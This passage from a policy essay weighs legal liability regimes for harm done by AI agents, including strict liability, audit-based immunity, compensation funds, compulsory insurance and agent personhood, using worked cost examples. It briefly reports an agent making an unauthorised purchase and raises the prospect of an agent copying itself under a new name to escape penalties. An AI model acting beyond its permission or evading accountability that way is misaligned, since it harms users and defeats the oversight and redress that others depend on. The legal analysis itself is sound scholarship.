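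Somebody has to bear the risk that the café has no money, and the developer, unlike the customer, can refuse to supply uninsured cafés or charge them more. The developer can still fairly object that it would be paying €40,000 for somebody else's fault. The case for full liability is weaker if the developer gave its model away and has no contract with the café.

A 2026 Colorado law divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explains that the law applies to certain discrimination claims over decisions that automated systems materially influenced.

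Lior adds that strict liability would affect how much businesses use agents, as well as how carefully they use them. It would remove the advantage an owner can gain under negligence law by replacing a human manager with software.

*Just Strict Liability* defends a similar rule on grounds of fairness. It argues that people owe one another a kind of care that requires understanding the situation, and that someone who hands that work to a machine no longer provides this care. That person should therefore compensate anyone the machine harms, even if using it was reasonable. The argument fits an agent that answers allergy questions. It has less force when the agent is more accurate than the barista it replaced, because many customers would prefer the more accurate answer even if it came from a machine.

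Lior's critics worry that strict liability would discourage innovation. Lior replies that a weaker rule would let the industry avoid paying for the harm it causes and would give it less reason to improve. The shop example supports that reply only partly, because strict developer liability without a defence led the owner to stop checking. Lior's rule avoids this if the owner is also a principal and must bear a share of the loss.

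A more practical objection is that companies may not know who the principal is until after an accident, which makes it hard to set prices or buy insurance. Lior accepts that identifying the principal is a problem but opposes naming one in advance, because control varies from case to case. Lior expects control to shift from developers to owners and operators as AI agents become common. That may not happen with rented agents, whose suppliers can change the instructions or the model overnight. A compromise would be to presume that the operator is a principal and let it prove that another company had control.

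Lior has since put more emphasis on existing law. *Addressing AI-Related Harms Through Existing Tort Doctrines* (Lior, 2024) argues that those doctrines are flexible enough to deal with AI. A year later, on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Lior (2025) discussed the case for applying agency law to AI agents. These positions are compatible if courts can extend the employer's rule on their own, but the UK panel of lawyers that rejected vicarious liability for AI would disagree.

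### Lawsuits, immunity and compensation funds

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares three approaches. The "stick" is ordinary tort liability, the "carrot" is immunity for developers that accept safety measures, and the "net" is a fund that compensates victims regardless of fault.

Haykel proposes shifting the burden of proof in tort law. If a claimant showed that an agent caused an injury by departing from published reliability methods or industry best practice, a court would presume the developer liable. The developer could then try to prove that it had met the standard. Haykel argues that developers can often prevent harm most cheaply because they control the design, the training data and the safety measures.

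The shop example shows a limit to that argument. The developer's precaution is cheaper, but making the developer pay for everything gives a worse result than making the owner pay, and the best result needs both. Any rule that shifts the burden of proof towards the developer should therefore still leave the owner a reason to check.

American rules on shared fault can instead leave the developer paying too little. Suppose an agent switches off a bakery's fridge and ruins $10,000 of cakes. The state allows a claim for such a loss, but the bakery was partly at fault because nobody checked the temperature. The table uses Haykel's count of the states and Washington, D.C., and omits South Dakota, which has its own rule.

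| Rule | Jurisdictions | Bakery 10% at fault | Bakery 50% at fault | Bakery 51% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any fault bars the claim | 5 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Fault of 50% or more bars it | 10 | $9,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Fault of 51% or more bars it | 23 | $9,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Fault only reduces it | 12 | $9,000 | $5,000 | $4,900 |

Haykel fears that developers will often persuade courts to put at least half the blame on users. Juries may soften the effect of a 51% bar, which denies any award to a victim who is more than half at fault. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Best and Donohue found that juries in states with this bar were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% than juries in states where fault only reduces the award. A bakery deciding whether to sue still can't count on a jury doing this.

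Burden-shifting also depends on settled industry standards, which negligence law still lacks. Haykel would therefore require developers to disclose more about their safety methods, so courts could learn what careful developers do.

The incentive for developers is quicker certainty about their liability. Haykel's main example is the May 2025 version of SB 813, a California bill that would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to audit developers. A developer that passed would have gained a defence against claims for injury and property damage.

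In the shop example, immunity in return for the €200 fix would produce the same €900 total as a negligence rule, without the argument about what a reasonable developer would have done. But that result depends on the auditor requiring the right fix. If a certificate required only €50 of paperwork that prevented nothing, the developer would do the paperwork and skip the fix. The owner would still check, and the total would be €300 plus €800 plus €50, or €1,150.

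Haykel argues that auditors might compete by being lenient, since they need developers as customers. Haykel adds that even a thorough audit might be out of date within weeks, and the attorney general might lack the expertise to notice. OpenAI had cleared Operator for a limited public release before the agent bought eggs for Fowler without asking him.

One of Haykel's refinements would give developers immunity only from claims by businesses and users that had chosen a certified agent. Injured outsiders could still sue. This is fairer, but it may give developers little reason to take part, because their contracts already protect them from most of their customers' claims. A cap on damages instead would be worth more to developers but could leave a badly injured customer without full compensation.

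A compensation fund for AI harms would spare victims the argument over fault. It would only need to confirm that a harm had occurred and fell into a category it covered. Haykel points to the American fund for vaccine injuries, which has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s, and to no-fault car insurance in 12 states. Haykel suggests starting with a narrow trial, such as unauthorised payments by financial agents above a minimum amount.

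A fund can remove the financial reason to be careful. Suppose 1,000 shops pay equal fees into a fund that covers all their losses. An owner who spends €300 on checking saves the fund €1,200 but lowers their own fee by only €1.20. If membership is voluntary, the makers of safer agents would also leave rather than pay for other agents' losses. Suppose half the agents cause €500 of losses each a year and the other half cause €3,500 each, so the average fee is €2,000. Once the makers of the safer half left, the fee for the rest would rise to €3,500.

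Compulsory membership of the fund would stop safer developers from leaving, and fees based on each company's record would reward care. The fund could also pay victims and then recover the money from whoever was responsible, as the US oil spill fund does. It would pay victims quickly but would still have to settle the same questions of fault and control afterwards, though with more money and expertise than most victims have.

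Haykel favours combining the approaches. Abraham and Sharkey similarly argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that no single rule will suit every use of AI or every kind of harm. For shops, a fund that compensates injured customers makes more sense than one that compensates owners for excess stock. Owners can limit their own spending, and refunding bad purchases would reward those who didn't.

### Compulsory insurance

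A law could require every business that uses an AI agent to insure against harm to outsiders, as drivers must in most countries. Herbosch suggests combining compulsory insurance with strict liability. The main benefit of insurance is that a victim could collect from the insurer even if the business had almost no assets.

Insurance could also correct the incentives of the poor café, which has €20,000 and a 1% annual chance of causing €200,000 of harm. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium is €2,000 without precautions, €800 with the owner's check and €400 with both precautions. An insured owner would pay €300 for the check to save €1,200 on the premium, and up to €400 more for an agent with the fix, which would give the developer a reason to make the fix.

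This works only if the insurer can tell which shops check and which agents are safer. If it charged everyone €2,000, the owner would again gain nothing from checking. Lior argues that insurers have long managed this problem by adjusting premiums, limiting payments and making policyholders pay part of each loss.

A law requiring insurance for AI agents would in effect ban small businesses from using them if no insurer sold cover at a price those businesses could afford. This is a real danger while insurers find the risk so hard to price. Large chains might be able to buy cover while independent cafés could not.

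The government could reduce that danger by starting with injuries to customers, where the need is greatest, and by sharing the cost of the very largest losses. It could also let an operator buy one policy covering all the businesses that use its agent. But if the legal minimum for coverage is low, victims could still receive far less than they lost, as in the New York taxi case.

There is little reason to require shop owners to insure their own stock against their AI agents' mistakes, because they already bear that loss and can decide whether insurance is worth buying.

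### Making the agent a legal person

Some scholars would let victims claim against the AI agent itself. According to Raji and Bashir, Hughes and colleagues favour limited legal personhood that would allow agents to make contracts and take responsibility for their conduct. The agent would need its own money or insurance.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide up as it finds useful. An agent could have the duty to pay for harm without having the right to vote, and nobody would first have to decide whether it was conscious.

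The main comparison is with ships, which can do great damage while their owners are far away or hidden behind a chain of companies. Maritime law therefore lets a claimant sue the ship, and a court can seize and sell it if the owner doesn't pay. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's funds or order someone to shut the agent down.

One proposal borrows from Roman law, under which a slave owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to trade with. The owner's liability was limited to that fund. Under the proposal, an AI agent would need capital or insurance before it could do business.

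The danger is that owners would use the agent's fund to limit their own liability. If a café could satisfy every claim by giving up its agent's €5,000 fund, a 1% annual chance of causing €200,000 of harm would cost it only €50 a year on average. It would have even less reason to check its agent than the café with €20,000. Lawmakers could avoid this by keeping the owner fully liable as well, but the benefit to victims would then come from the extra money, which a law could require without making the agent a person.

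Herbosch adds that lawmakers would have to define what an agent could legally do, give it property and appoint a human to represent it. Kim (2023) warns in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency* that describing AI as autonomous can distract from the human decisions behind a harm. This could easily happen with Luna, which said a failed store would be "my failure" even though Andon Labs chose its budget, tools and freedom.

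Lior recounts that a European Parliament report suggested "electronic persons" as a possible future status for advanced robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the European Commission left the idea out of its AI strategy in 2018.

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law has always used intent to assign responsibility rather than to describe what someone was thinking. Courts could therefore use existing rules to attribute an agent's conduct to identifiable people and companies, without treating the agent as a person.

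Leibo and colleagues reply that sometimes nobody can be identified. An owner may hide behind anonymous companies, or may die while the agent keeps earning enough to pay for its servers. Requiring every agent to have a named owner would not help once that owner had disappeared. The only possible claim might then be against the agent's own funds.

That is a good argument for letting courts seize an ownerless agent's money, but it has little bearing on the shop or the café, whose owner is easy to find. Leibo and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with ships. Unlike a ship, an agent facing a penalty might copy itself and continue under a new name. They propose registering agents, tying each identity to a substantial deposit, and having the companies that supply the underlying models refuse service to unregistered agents. Those companies would have to enforce the system,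 and a victim could find them much more easily than a runaway agent.
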